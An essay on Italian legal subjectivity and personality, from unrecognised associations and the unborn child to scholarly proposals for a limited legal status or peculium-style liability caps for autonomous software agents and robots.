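# Legal subjectivity and legal personality in Italian law, and the case for a limited legal status for AI

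## Legal subjects and legal persons in Italian private law

Italian private law distinguishes legal subjects from legal persons. A legal subject (soggetto giuridico) is any entity to which the law can attribute at least some rights or duties. An organisation is a legal person (persona giuridica) if it is a legal subject whose assets are fully separate from those of its members, so that its creditors can reach only what the organisation itself owns. Some legal subjects, such as the unrecognised association (associazione non riconosciuta), are not legal persons. Most Italian political parties and trade unions take this form, as do many clubs. An unrecognised association can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name without legal personality. This distinction interested writers on AI, among them Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, because it suggests that a legal system can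 give an entity some rights and duties without granting it full personhood.

### The basic concepts

Strazzera's doctoral thesis at the University of Cagliari, *Automazione ed autonomia nell'attività giuridica* (2026), collects the definitions that Italian civil lawyers use. Legal subjectivity (soggettività giuridica) is the status of a "centre" to which the law can attribute rights and duties. Legal capacity (capacità giuridica) is the ability to hold them. Most Italian writers treat these as two descriptions of the same thing, so that an entity is a subject exactly to the extent that it has legal capacity. A minority, following Natalino Irti, holds that there is no general status of subject, only subjects of particular rules. Strazzera thinks the two groups are partly discussing different things, since one has in mind the potential to hold rights and the other the actual link between a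 holder and a right.

Capacity to act (capacità d'agire) is the ability to perform acts with legal effect on one's own affairs, such as making a contract. It presupposes legal capacity, since nobody can manage interests they cannot hold, but a person can have legal capacity without capacity to act. A newborn who inherits a house, for example, owns it but cannot sell it. Under article 1389 of the Civil Code, a representative chosen by the person they represent needs only to be able to understand and will the particular contract, provided that the person represented has full capacity. A sensible seventeen-year-old can therefore buy a car on behalf of an adult, but not on their own account.

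Organisations act through the people who serve as their organs. The common view is that the organisation itself has capacity to act and exercises it through them. Angelo Falzea, whose 1960 encyclopaedia entry on capacity is still a reference point, argued instead that the capacity belongs to the human being who acts, and that the law attributes the act to the organisation. Both sides accept that an entity can be a legal subject without capacity to act.

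For organisations, legal personality (personalità giuridica) is the fuller status that brings full asset separation (autonomia patrimoniale perfetta). Strazzera places it at the top of a scale, above bodies that can hold nearly all the rights relevant to their interests but lack full asset separation. Bodies whose capacity covers only certain matters rank below those.

Falzea would have rejected the lower end of that scale. He saw a legal system as a connected whole and a subject as a point where all of its rules meet, so nobody could be a subject for only a few rules. He also held that equality requires the same capacity for everyone, and that a "partial" subject would be an entity with a general incapacity, and therefore not a subject, to which the law had somehow granted exceptions. C. Massimo Bianca, who wrote a leading treatise on civil law, accepted partial capacity and gave the condominium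 as an instance. Strazzera sides with Bianca. On equality this position seems right, because the principle forbids ranking human beings and it is hard to see how it bears on limiting a condominium's powers. The objection about the unity of the system is harder to dismiss, because recognising a partial subject always leaves open which of the remaining rules apply to it.

### How an organisation becomes a legal person

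To acquire legal personality, an association needs a founding deed in notarial form and then recognition by the state. Under Presidential Decree no. 361 of 2000, recognition consists of entry in a register of legal persons. The prefectures keep these registers, but the regions keep their own for bodies that work in regional matters within a single region. The applicants file the deed and the statute and document the association's assets. The prefect then has 120 days to check that the founders have followed the rules, that the purpose is possible and lawful, and that the assets are adequate to it. Before the decree, the authorities could also judge whether the association deserved recognition, but they now examine only legality, as teaching material from the Università di Cagliari explains.

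Charities and similar bodies have a second route to legal personality under article 22 of the Third Sector Code, the statute on non-profit organisations (text published by Cesvot, a Tuscan support centre for volunteering). On this route, a notary checks that the requirements are met and files the deed with the national third-sector register. The code requires assets of at least €15,000 for an association and €30,000 for a foundation, instead of "adequate" assets. Companies such as the S.p.A. (joint-stock company) and the S.r.l. (limited liability company) become legal persons when they enter the business register.

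In each case, the organisation alone becomes liable for its debts, with its own assets, as Article 22 provides for associations and foundations. Morotti argues in *Una soggettività a geometrie variabili per lo statuto giuridico dei robot* that this liability rule is separate from being a legal subject. An organisation is a subject because it is distinct from the people who make it up, and it remains one even where some of those people must help to pay its debts.

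### Unrecognised associations and their debts

Three short articles of the Civil Code set out the basic rules for associations that have not obtained recognition, whether or not they have asked for it. Regione Friuli Venezia Giulia's *Estratto dal codice civile* gives the articles in full.

- Article 36 leaves the internal order and administration to the members' agreements. The association can sue and defend itself through whoever holds the presidency or direction under those agreements.
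- Article 37 creates a common fund out of the members' contributions and whatever the association buys with them. As long as the association lasts, no member can demand a division of the fund, or take out a share on leaving.
- Article 38 lets third parties enforce against the fund the obligations that the association's representatives take on. The people who acted in the association's name and on its behalf are also liable, personally and jointly.

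The separation of assets is therefore partial. Article 37 protects the fund from the members, but article 38 makes the people who acted on the association's behalf personally liable for its debts as well.

Suppose an association owes a supplier €50,000, has €20,000 in its fund, and has no other creditors. Its president signed the order.

If the association is a legal person, the supplier collects €20,000 and loses the other €30,000. Neither the president nor the members owe anything. In a third-sector association, once losses have reduced the minimum assets by more than a third, as they have here, the board must also promptly call the members together to restore the minimum; convert, merge or dissolve the association; or continue it without legal personality.

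If the association is unrecognised, the supplier can take the €20,000 from the fund and claim the remaining €30,000 from the president, or claim the whole €50,000 from the president at once, because article 38 does not require creditors to exhaust the fund first. A president who pays can seek reimbursement from the association, but the fund will cover only €20,000. If the president has no money, the supplier is no better off than with a recognised association. Members who took no part in the order lose at most what they have already contributed, whichever form the association has, so only those who act for it take on extra liability when it is unrecognised. The Code treats committees, such as those that raise money for a monument, more severely. If a committee lacks legal personality, all its members are personally liable for its obligations.

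The president is liable because outsiders cannot look up an unrecognised association in a public register. Barela argues in *Capacità di obbligare il fondo comune* that this purpose limits Article 38. The article presupposes someone with the power to commit the common fund, so it does not cover a person who signs without authority, although courts have used it to hold associations liable for such acts.

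In larger organisations, it may be unclear whose fund is liable for a debt. The local branch of a union or party can be either an office of the national body or an association in its own right. Alamanni (2024), in *Nuove forme di soggettività*, observes that the question often arises when someone has to establish who is responsible for a branch's debts. The assets a creditor can pursue then depend on whether the group within the association is a separate legal subject.

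### From the 1942 Code to judgment no. 86

When the Code appeared in 1942, jurists generally held that an organisation needed recognition to be a legal subject at all. On that view, an unrecognised association was only a set of agreements among its members. The Code's light regulation of these associations proved useful after the war. According to Fiscosport's *Gli aspetti civilistici dell'associazionismo*, the unrecognised association seemed for some decades an ideal way to rebuild political and social pluralism beyond the reach of public authority. In the 1970s, courts and scholars became more concerned about individuals and minorities inside powerful associations, and began to read the Code's articles together with article 2 of the Constitution, which protects the person both alone and within social groups.

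The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, has treated unrecognised associations as legal subjects since its judgment no. 4252 of 1976. The most authoritative recent account of that position is in *N. 86 Sentenza 21 maggio* (2025), the Constitutional Court's judgment no. 86, filed on 26 June 2025. The Constitutional Court wrote that an association no longer needs recognition to be a legal subject. An unrecognised association is an autonomous centre of rights and duties because it has an organisation (article 36), assets (article 37) and a purpose of its own. It lacks full asset separation, which matters mainly for its relations with outsiders.

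The dispute concerned a training body, IAL Campania, which was an unrecognised association until July 2010 and then became a limited liability company. After it went into compulsory liquidation, its liquidator sued a former director for diverting funds between 2004 and 2014. The director received the claim on 23 October 2019. The limitation period was ten years, so claims over funds diverted before 23 October 2009 were time-barred unless the period had been suspended. Article 2941, number 7, of the Civil Code suspends it for liability claims between "legal persons" and their directors while the directors remain in office, but IAL Campania was not a legal person in the years at issue.

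The company asked the judges to interpret the rule as also covering unrecognised associations. The Constitutional Court held that the rule is exceptional and cannot be extended by analogy, and struck it down to the extent that it excluded those associations. Whether or not it is recognised, an organisation has trouble discovering its directors' misconduct and suing over it while those directors are still in charge. The difference in treatment was therefore unreasonable under article 3 of the Constitution, and it also impaired the right to legal protection in article 24.

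The judgment can support two readings of how much the distinction still matters. In substance it matters less than before, because lack of personality no longer justifies worse treatment on this point in relations between an organisation and its directors. The way the Constitutional Court reached that result suggests more caution, because a subject without personality does not automatically benefit from an exceptional rule that refers to "legal persons", however well established its subjectivity. The Court had to correct the same provision for limited partnerships in 1998 and for general partnerships in 2015, so covering three kinds of organisation took three judgments over 27 years.

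### Partnerships, condominiums and the unborn child

Partnerships are the simplest of the remaining cases. They lack legal personality even when they are on the business register, yet they hold rights and duties in their own name. Unlike in associations, all the partners in a general partnership are liable for its debts, whether or not they took part in the transaction. Rizzuti (2023), in *Soggettività e tecnica*, adds business networks to the list of examples, along with the trust, which counts as a subject for tax law but not for every purpose of private law. Subjectivity can therefore vary between branches of law.

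The condominium, the body formed by the owners of flats in one building, has an administrator, an assembly and a budget. The Court of Cassation traditionally called it a mere management body, with no legal existence apart from the owners. The Court's Joint Sections, the enlarged panel that resolves conflicts in the case law, moved away from this view in judgment no. 19663 of 2014. They held that the condominium, not the individual owners, could claim compensation for an excessively long trial to which it had been a party, and remarked that recent reforms pointed to an autonomous legal subjectivity. In judgment no. 10934 of 2019, the Joint Sections drew back. They held that each owner keeps an individual power to sue and to appeal in litigation over the common parts of a building, and that the condominium does not displace the owners as a separate subject would. Bianca's idea of partial capacity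 is compatible with both rulings, but it gives no basis for predicting which powers a court will grant next.

Under the Code, legal capacity begins at birth. A child already conceived can inherit and receive gifts, but these rights depend on the child being born. The traditional reading is that these provisions prepare for a future subject and do not create a present one. A 2004 statute on assisted reproduction cast doubt on this reading because it protects the rights of all the subjects involved, "including the conceived child". Judgment no. 10741 of 2009 concerned a child born with serious malformations after the mother had taken a fertility drug. The Court of Cassation declared the conceived child a legal subject with interests in life, health and being born healthy, although the child could claim damages only once born.

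That position did not last long. In judgment no. 16754 of 2012, which concerned a child with Down's syndrome, the same court allowed the child's claim but described the unborn as an object of protection, not a subject. The Joint Sections followed this approach to the unborn in judgment no. 25767 of 2015, but refused the child's claim because Italian law recognises no right not to be born. They reasoned that subjectivity is a technique for attributing rights and duties, and that the law can protect the unborn without it. This change of position weakens any argument that an entity is a legal subject simply because the law protects it.

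These cases reflect an old dispute about what a collective subject is. Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only human beings are subjects by nature and that the legal person is a fiction the legislator adds. Otto von Gierke answered that organisations are real, with a life and will that the law merely acknowledges. Tullio Ascarelli mocked such entities as "omoni" (big men). A third group, in which Strazzera places Ascarelli, Floriano D'Alessandro and Francesco Galgano, treats the legal person as shorthand for a special set of rules about relations among people. For D'Alessandro, the statement that a company owns a building is an abbreviated statement about its members. Massimo Basile and Falzea took a middle position. They held that organisations generate interests that can't be reduced to those of their members. Such interests are necessary for a separate subject to exist but not sufficient,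 since the law still has to decide whether to recognise it.

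## From software agents to Pagallo's accountable robots, 2002 to 2018

In 2002 the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor asked whether software agents were new legal subjects. A software agent is a program that searches for goods or services, negotiates and closes deals for a user who does not approve each step. Sartor's question arose from contract law, which requires an intention behind every agreement.

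### Sartor's question

Suppose a hotel's program and a traveller's program agree on a room while both users are asleep. Lawyers can treat each program as a tool, like a fax machine, and count whatever it sends as its user's own declaration. This works well if the user has fixed the terms in advance, but it becomes a fiction once the program chooses the counterparty and the price.

Mistakes are even harder to deal with. When a human representative makes a contract, the judge looks at what the representative knew and wanted, except on points that the represented person had already settled (articles 1390 and 1391 of the Civil Code). Suppose the hotel's program offers a €900 room for €9. The hotelier wants to annul the contract for mistake but never thought about this room, and the law does not recognise the program as having a mind that could have made the mistake.

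Sartor considered making the agent a legal person with its own assets, so that the user would risk only what they had put into it. But an agent has no fixed location, so an unpaid creditor would not know where to sue. Its user can delete it or leave it on a disk that nobody can reach. It can also split into modules or multiply into identical copies, and then nobody can tell which of them owes the money. As partial remedies, Sartor suggested that the agent's domicile could be the seat of the institution that holds its assets, and that only acts signed with a particular digital signature could count as the agent's own.

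He still thought this route hardly feasible, given the technology and legal scholarship of the time. Entrepreneurs could get similar results by forming companies that trade online through agents. The company would be the party to the contract, the agent's will would count as the company's, and limited liability would protect the company's members. He therefore leaned towards answering no. The signature remedy suggests another reason for that answer. It identifies the debtor by an account and a key, so the program behind them could change every day without affecting the debt.

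Seven years later, in *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, Sartor (2009) returned to the problem of intention. He argued that people understand a software agent's behaviour best by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and that these states matter legally when users delegate choices to the agent without reviewing them. He therefore proposed recognising agents' legal capacity to act as their users' representatives. A judge could then ask what the hotel's program "believed" about the price without deciding whether the program can own anything.

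### Pagallo's three levels

Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, proposed a more general scheme in his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots*. The scheme has three levels, and the law could place a robot at any of them. Pagallo restates these levels in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018).

- A legal person has rights and duties of its own. Human beings and companies are at this level.
- An accountable agent can create rights and obligations in civil law without being a legal person. Pagallo calls this status legal agenthood, and his usual example is the Roman slave who trades.
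- A source of other people's liability makes someone else answerable, as a defective product does its manufacturer. Most legal systems have so far put robots here.

A delivery robot that breaks a shop window fits the lowest level, since the only question is which human being or company pays. A program that orders stock for the shop may fit the middle level. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, argues that lawyers reach poor results when they treat such programs as mere tools. He thinks users should be able to annul a contract if the other side must have noticed that the machine got the price wrong. He wants rules that stop robots' decisions from ruining their owners and also protect anyone who deals with the robots. He notes that Roman lawyers faced the same two demands when slaves did business.

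### How the peculium worked

The Roman device that interests Pagallo is the peculium, the assets that a master let a slave manage. It worked in four steps.

1. The head of a household handed a slave, or a son under his power, some money or goods. They remained the master's property, since a slave could own nothing.
2. The slave traded with them. A creditor could not sue the slave, and under the old civil law the slave's contracts did not bind the master either.
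3. The praetor, the magistrate who controlled access to the courts, gave the creditor an action against the master, the *actio de peculio*.
4. The judge valued the peculium, subtracted what the slave owed the master, and ordered the master to pay the debt up to the remaining value.

In the earlier example, a supplier has an unpaid bill of €50,000. If a slave managing a peculium worth €20,000 had placed the order, the supplier could sue the master but would collect only €20,000 and lose the other €30,000, however rich the master was. If the slave also owed the master €5,000, the supplier would collect only €15,000.

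| Who placed the order | Separate legal subject? | What the supplier can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised association | Yes, and a legal person | €20,000, from the association |
| Unrecognised association | Yes, but not a legal person | €50,000, from the fund and the president who signed |
| Slave with a peculium | No | €20,000, from the master |

Under the peculium, the master's liability is capped even though the slave is not a separate holder of rights. An unrecognised association is a separate legal subject, but its president's liability has no cap. A legal system can therefore limit an owner's liability without creating a new legal subject, and creating one does not by itself limit anyone's liability.

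The cap also had exceptions. Creditors could claim the full debt if the master had authorised the particular transaction, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the business fell within that appointment. If part of the slave's purchases had benefited the master, he owed that value on top of the peculium. A master could restrict a shop manager's powers by posting a clear notice outside the shop, in the language of the place. The jurist Paul concluded that a notice forbidding business with the slave Januarius excluded the master's full liability, but that creditors could still claim up to the value of the peculium.

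### The electronic person and the experts' letter

The discussion moved from law journals to the European Parliament on 16 February 2017, when the Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to study possible solutions, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and limited liability for owners or manufacturers who pay into a fund. The last item, 59(f), was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that this personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

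The wording covers both paying for damage, which is mainly a matter of tort law, and dealing with third parties, which is mainly a matter of contract. Pagallo adds that the Parliament left it unclear whether an electronic person would be a full legal person, an accountable agent, or both. The limited liability offered elsewhere in paragraph 59 is closer to the peculium and needs no new status.

In April 2018, a group of experts in AI, robotics and law published an open letter to the Commission against the proposal. They rejected three models for a robot's status. Giving robots the same personhood as human beings would give them human rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A company needs human beings to represent and direct it, and a trust, in which one person manages assets for another's benefit, needs a human trustee, so neither model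 would remove human responsibility. The Commission's communication on AI that month did not mention electronic persons and promised guidance on product liability instead.

### Apples and oranges

Pagallo thinks that both camps mix up accountable agents, his apples, with legal persons, his oranges. He finds four such confusions.

Pagallo rejects the belief that only a legal person can act with legal effect. His counterexample is the European Union, which existed for almost two decades without legal personality and still acted as an agent in law. The treaties did not confer formal personality until 2009, but the Union had by then concluded agreements with other states in its own name, for instance on its police mission in Bosnia, and many lawyers inferred that it was already a subject of international law. In Italian terms, the Union before 2009 looks more like a subject without personality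 than an agent that is not a subject.

Pagallo also sees a moral confusion in some writers' claim that robots ought to be persons if they make contracts, because a class of agents without rights would resemble slaves. He answers that legal agenthood concerns efficient transactions and has nothing to do with dignity. He says anyone who wants full personhood for robots must first show that they are conscious, can suffer or have some other quality for which the law protects human beings. In his judgement, the robots of 2018 had none of these qualities.

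The comparison with companies involves a similar leap, from the economic benefit of efficient dealings to full personality. Pagallo replies that incorporation is only one of several techniques. Legislators could also use registers of agents, insurance or a modern peculium, so they have more options than the three models in the experts' letter. He adds that the rights of companies vary from country to country, and that most European companies lack the political rights of American ones. Treating a robot like a company therefore leaves open which rights it would have.

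The last confusion is to argue that robots can't be persons because nobody can hold them to account. Young children and people with severe mental illness are legal persons, although the law does not hold them fully accountable, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui river a legal person. Pagallo also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that robots can't be accountable agents because they do not qualify as persons.

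### The "two abuses"

The argument about accountability comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned in 2017 of two abuses of robot personhood. People could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and robots could violate human rights without anyone being held accountable. Even if the law made owners fund a robot's account, the money could run out, and a court can't jail a robot for insolvency. They cite as a precedent the International Tin Council, an organisation of states with its own legal personality. When it defaulted on huge debts, the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that its creditors could not recover them from the member states.

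Pagallo accepts that the danger is real, but replies that impunity already exists without any new status, because when many people and programs contribute to a result it can be impossible to establish who was responsible. He treats it as an empirical question whether registers, insurance or a peculium would reduce that impunity. He also insists that the objection concerns accountability, while personhood depends on other reasons.

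This last point is correct but does not answer the shield objection, because the cap on liability creates the shield, whether or not the debtor is called a "person". The supplier in the example loses €30,000 whether the debtor is a recognised association or a master whose slave holds a peculium. An owner who gives a purchasing program €20,000 and lets it order €50,000 of goods is equally protected whether or not the program is a legal person. The empirical reply is better, and it depends on details such as a minimum fund, compulsory insurance and full liability for owners who deliberately keep the fund too small.

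Pagallo ends *Apples, oranges, robots* with three recommendations:

- set aside full legal personhood for robots in the medium term;
- take seriously new forms of accountability in contract and tort, such as a peculium for autonomous vehicles, which he regards as the reasonable part of the 2017 resolution;
- test them through legal experiments, like the special zones where Japan has tried out robots since 2003.

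Pagallo's proposal for shared driverless cars changes the function of the peculium. He presents their "digital peculium" as the counterpart of the Italian public fund for road accident victims, which adds to what victims receive by paying when the ordinary sources of compensation fail. The Roman peculium, by contrast, limited what creditors received. A fund built into a car could do either, depending on whether the owner and manufacturer still have to pay once it is empty.

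Experiments in a special zone can produce data on how often robots cause harm, which insurers need to set premiums. They are less likely to show whether owners would deliberately underfund their robots, since participants in a supervised trial have good reason to behave well.

### Legal agenthood and legal subjectivity

Pagallo does not mention the unrecognised association in either of the 2018 papers. He writes about agenthood and personhood and does not use the Italian distinction between subjectivity and personality. But his middle level resembles legal subjectivity in some ways. Both fall short of full personality, and neither depends on consciousness or dignity. Both let the law attach legal effects to an entity's dealings without giving it every right a person has.

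Pagallo's accountable agent has a weaker status than an unrecognised association when it comes to ownership. The association owns its fund, but the agent may create rights and obligations only for someone else, and in the Roman model even the assets it manages belong to the master. Pagallo defines a person in the modern sense as a legal subject with rights and duties of its own. By that definition, an unrecognised association would belong to his top level, that of persons. His threshold for personhood is therefore lower than that of Italian law, which treats the association as a legal subject but not as a legal person.

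The closest concept to legal agenthood in the Civil Code is representation. But article 1389 assumes that the representative is already a legal subject, while Pagallo's agent would need no legal capacity at all. His category is not fully settled, because it also includes agents that act "in their own interest", again with slaves as the example. An agent that kept the benefit of its contracts would need some capacity to hold rights, which would make it a partial subject in C. Massimo Bianca's sense.

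### The objections from Roman law

The comparison between machines and slaves predates the computer. Fritz Günther, who wrote on the law of automatic machines in 1892, likened the automaton to the Roman slave, and the Italian jurist Antonio Cicu rejected the comparison in 1901. By 2025, historians of Roman law had developed the case against the comparison in much more detail.

Their main objection is that slaves were human beings and that Roman jurists treated them as human. Pagallo writes that slaves in Roman law were "neither legal persons nor proper humans". But the jurist Gaius began the law of persons by dividing all human beings into free people and slaves, and the only explicit denial that slaves had a *persona* is in a fifth-century imperial law. Masters could free their slaves, who often became citizens, and the emperor Antoninus Pius ordered the sale of slaves whose masters had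 treated them with intolerable cruelty. The modern proposals would give a legal position to things that have never had one, whereas Roman law withheld rights from people who could have held them.

The historians also object that writers on robots detach the peculium from the rules around it. The peculium limited the master's liability without abolishing it, and it operated alongside actions that made some masters liable in full. It also applied to contracts, whereas for a slave's wrongs the master had to pay the penalty or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over a used robot would be poor compensation for an injury. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a peculium to cover road accidents, because a pedestrian, unlike a supplier, cannot ask about the fund beforehand.

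Ownership of the fund creates a further dilemma. If the robot owns it, the robot is already a legal subject, and the peculium has not avoided the question of whether it should be one. If the robot's owner keeps the fund, the robot has no status of its own, and the peculium only limits the owner's liability.

Pagallo can accept much of this. In *Apples, oranges, robots* he says he is not proposing to adopt any Roman solution. A cap on liability works the same way whatever kind of agent incurs the debt, and even critics of the slave analogy accept that the peculium and its related actions can be a model for dividing liability between owners and creditors. Italian company law already contains something similar. Under articles 2447-bis and following of the Civil Code, a joint-stock company can set aside part of its assets for a specific business. It is then normally liable for that business's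 contracts only up to the value of those assets, but remains fully liable for wrongful acts. This creates no new legal subject, and a company could use it for a business run by software agents.

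## Proposals for a limited legal subjectivity, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, several writers, most of them Italian, asked whether software itself could have a legal status below personality. Morotti proposed letting robots act in property matters without owning anything. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor proposed in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (2021) that legal subjectivity serve as a provisional category while legislators decide on personality.

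### A robot that acts but owns nothing

Morotti, whose chapter appeared in 2020, thinks a legislator can decide who pays for a robot's debts or damage without deciding whether the robot is a legal subject, as with unrecognised associations. With self-driving cars, for example, she expects liability to move from drivers and owners to the manufacturer, and to a public guarantee fund if the manufacturer has met its safety duties. She therefore disagrees with lawyers who, as is common, defend a legal status for AI as a protection for the people who deal with it, since a legal subject would, at least in theory, have assets to pay them with.

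Morotti does not think that a robot resembles an association, however. The law recognises organisations because they let people pursue aims together that none could reach alone, and deal with outsiders as a unit. A robot has no members and does not unite anyone. She calls AI systems "individualità non umane" (non-human individualities), unlike both human beings and organisations.

The objection that a program has no members rules out simply applying the rules on associations to it, but it is weaker as a claim about organisations in general, since a foundation has no members and is still a legal person. In practice, it matters more that a foundation has human administrators and a program does not. If a program places an order by itself, no human has acted for it in the sense of article 38, so nobody would bear personal liability under that article unless the legislator rewrote it to name the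 user.

Morotti argues that defining legal subjects as only human beings and groups of human beings would decide in advance that robots must remain things. She therefore does not draw that conclusion, but examines robots under three headings that jurists use to classify a person's interests: being, having and acting.

The category of "being" covers rights such as those to privacy, one's name and one's image. Robots can learn and reason, but Morotti finds that they lack an emotional life and a place in a family or community. The right to a name prevents confusion, but it also protects an identity that robots lack, made up of the moral and political values a person stands for.

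"Having" covers ownership. Morotti argues that a robot is not currently a legal subject, so a fund of its own would be an estate without an owner. She also asks how creditors would proceed, how the robot could give guarantees, and what would happen to its contracts if it stopped working or became insolvent. She prefers to attribute all its assets and contracts to the user. Her first argument is circular, since the question is whether to make the robot a legal subject. The practical difficulties are real, but companies raise many of the same ones, and legislators dealt with them through rules on directors, winding-up and insolvency.

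Morotti sees a case for recognition in AI systems' ability to act. A trading system may decide to buy 100 shares at a particular price and time without anyone's approval, and nobody can undo the trade merely because one party was a machine. For her, it is enough that advanced systems act beyond their users' control, in ways the users could not foresee, and she leaves aside whether the systems have a will.

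Morotti concludes with an "attenuated" subjectivity of "variable geometry". The robot has capacity to act in property matters but no legal capacity, so it could sell a house but never own one, the reverse of the newborn heir's position. She describes present robots this way and allows for wider rights as their abilities grow.

### The objection that there are no half-subjects

Morotti anticipates the objection that an entity either is a legal subject or is not. To have capacity to act, an entity seems to need rights and duties of its own that its acts can change.

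She first replies that jurists built the whole theory of the legal subject around the human being. Legal capacity belongs to human beings by nature, so the law can leave it out when it deals with something else. Jurists already had trouble applying legal capacity and capacity to act to organisations, and she sees no reason to force robots into a scheme that predates them.

Her second reply is that the concept of legal subjectivity has changed over time and can change again. The idea that everyone acquires a general legal capacity at birth is fairly modern. In the relatively recent past, Italian law denied legal subjectivity to some people on racial or political grounds, which is why article 22 of the Constitution now forbids depriving anyone of legal capacity for political reasons.

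Both replies show that a legislator could alter the concept, but not that capacity to act makes sense without legal capacity. The usual reason for linking the two is that nobody can manage interests they cannot hold. A better reply is that this reason covers only acts on one's own account, whereas Morotti's robot acts on its user's account, as the Roman slave did for a master. But the robot's capacity is then hard to distinguish from a representative's power, or from Pagallo's legal agenthood, and it is unclear what the word "subject" adds. It may add access to the rules on representation, since Morotti accepts Sartor's point that robots cannot be representatives unless they are subjects.

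Other Italian writers use similar language for slightly different ideas. *Brevi riflessioni sullo status delle "persone elettroniche"* (Farina, 2021) suggests breaking legal status into its elements to create attenuated electronic personalities with intermediate levels of protection. *Dagli animali agli automi* (D'Urso, 2023) cites Morotti's variable geometry as a model of "circumscribed and limited" entitlements, although the robot Morotti describes has none.

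### Subjectivity before personality

According to Novelli and colleagues, an entity is a legal subject if at least one rule gives it a right or a duty, or allows it to acquire one when certain facts occur. They also describe personality statuses that go beyond this minimum, each with its own set of rights and duties. The most familiar status, which human beings and companies share, is the general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, for instance from contracts and torts.

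The proposals cover only systems that choose their own means of reaching a goal, such as trading bots or care robots, and not translation programs. Existing liability rules may work badly for these systems. A careful user may not be liable for negligence when a sound system makes a harmful choice, while strict liability could be too harsh on users or discourage producers. Forming a separate company for each system could be expensive.

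Novelli and colleagues base their case for subjectivity as an intermediate concept on the structure of personality. Legal rules state who is a person and what follows from being one. These rules rest on reasons such as dignity, sentience, cognitive ability and economic convenience. People disagree about how much each reason counts, and Novelli and colleagues hold that none is sufficient alone. Subjectivity lets lawyers agree that an entity needs some legal recognition before they agree on a full status for it. The law could then protect certain AI systems, let them carry out certain legal activities or just limit their users' liability, while personality remained undecided. The review of their status could also end in a refusal if other rules served the purpose better.

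A shared concept of subjectivity is particularly attractive in Europe, where each state decides who counts as a person. It would let national legislators fill in the details and, for example, limit the status to contract law.

However, not all three of these options fit the definition. A rule that only limits users' liability gives the AI system no right or duty, so it does not make the system a subject.

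Novelli and colleagues draw two parallels with existing law. The first is the unborn child, whom Italian judges described as a legal subject, though not a person, when they awarded damages for injuries before birth. By 2021 this was a weak precedent, because the Court of Cassation had gone back to protecting the unborn without treating them as subjects. A legislator could likewise regulate AI's contracts without giving it any status.

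The second parallel is with unincorporated associations and partnerships. Legal systems give them different powers according to their purpose and composition, and the same type of body may be a legal person in one country but not in another. This supports the claim that status can vary in degree, but gives less support to the idea that subjectivity is transitional. Italian unrecognised associations have remained subjects without personality for decades, and an AI system could also stay in that position.

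For general personality, Novelli and colleagues prefer legislation to judicial interpretation, because AI systems are new and differ so much from existing persons that analogies are highly questionable, and because the decision has political consequences for the role of AI in society. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues later added in *AI as Legal Persons* (2024) that courts are unlikely to grant personhood on their own, although some authors think they could. The case law on the unborn child supports the preference for legislation, since judges created a new legal subject and abandoned it three years later.

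### An AI agent with a €50,000 debt

Novelli and colleagues also suggest how to tell when subjectivity is turning into full personality. At first, the law might partly shield users from liability and give legal effect to the system's contracts, if the system meets standards of safety, transparency and reliability. Subjectivity is turning into personality once users and owners risk only the resources they have committed to the system. This limit must apply to liability for both contracts and harm, and may depend on conditions such as the absence of fraud.

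Suppose a firm gives a purchasing agent an account with €20,000, and the agent orders goods for €50,000. The firm could easily pay the difference.

| Legal rule | Supplier collects | Supplier loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is the firm's tool | €50,000 | Nothing |
| The agent has Morotti's attenuated subjectivity | €50,000 | Nothing |
| The law caps the firm's liability at €35,000 | €35,000 | €15,000 |
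| The firm risks only what it committed | €20,000 | €30,000 |

Only the last rule passes the test. The supplier is then in the same position as a creditor of a recognised association. If the firm had used the agent to order goods it never intended to pay for, the condition about fraud would not be met and the supplier could claim the full €50,000.

The test limits liability for harm in a way that neither the peculium nor the assets an Italian company sets aside for a business normally do. If the agent controlled a delivery robot that caused €50,000 of injuries, the victim would collect only €20,000.

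A limit on the firm's liability does not by itself show that the agent is a person. In contract, the peculium would have given creditors the same €20,000, although the slave was not a separate subject. The test also leaves out who owns the account. If the account still belongs to the firm and the firm owes its bank €15,000, the bank can seize that sum from the account, leaving only €5,000 for the supplier. A recognised association's assets, by contrast, are safe from its members' personal creditors. To give the agent an equivalent status, a legislator would also have to protect its fund from the firm's creditors.

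### Is Morotti's robot a subject?

Morotti's robot is not a subject under the definition given by Novelli and colleagues. No rule gives it a right or a duty, and it cannot acquire one, because every contract it makes takes effect for the user. It is also not a subject under the prevailing Italian view, which equates subjectivity with legal capacity.

Two points in Novelli and colleagues' account could narrow the gap. First, they list powers among the positions that a person in law can hold, and the ability to bind a user by contract is a power. Their minimum definition, however, mentions only rights and duties. Second, they call AI systems "quasi-holders" of legal positions when the systems' contracts have legal effect, even if the resulting rights and duties belong to the users. This describes Morotti's robot quite well, but a quasi-holder is very close to the "quasi-subject" whose existence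 her imagined critic denies.

Morotti says liability should not guide the decision about subjectivity, while Novelli and colleagues use it to mark when personality begins. These positions are compatible because one concerns subjectivity and the other personality. Only Novelli and colleagues' proposal changes the amount at stake for the supplier, but Morotti's could still affect the validity of the contract, for instance if a judge had to decide whose mistake about the price counts.

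### A technical status for particular applications

In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* (2022), Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, who work in Pisa, reject any category between subjects and objects. They argue that an entity either can hold rights or can only be the object of other people's rights. A company may be a subject in one relationship and an object in another, but this does not create a third category. Their argument counts against Morotti's wish to place robots between things and subjects. It is a weaker objection to the definition based on one right or duty, because an entity that holds a single right is already a subject.

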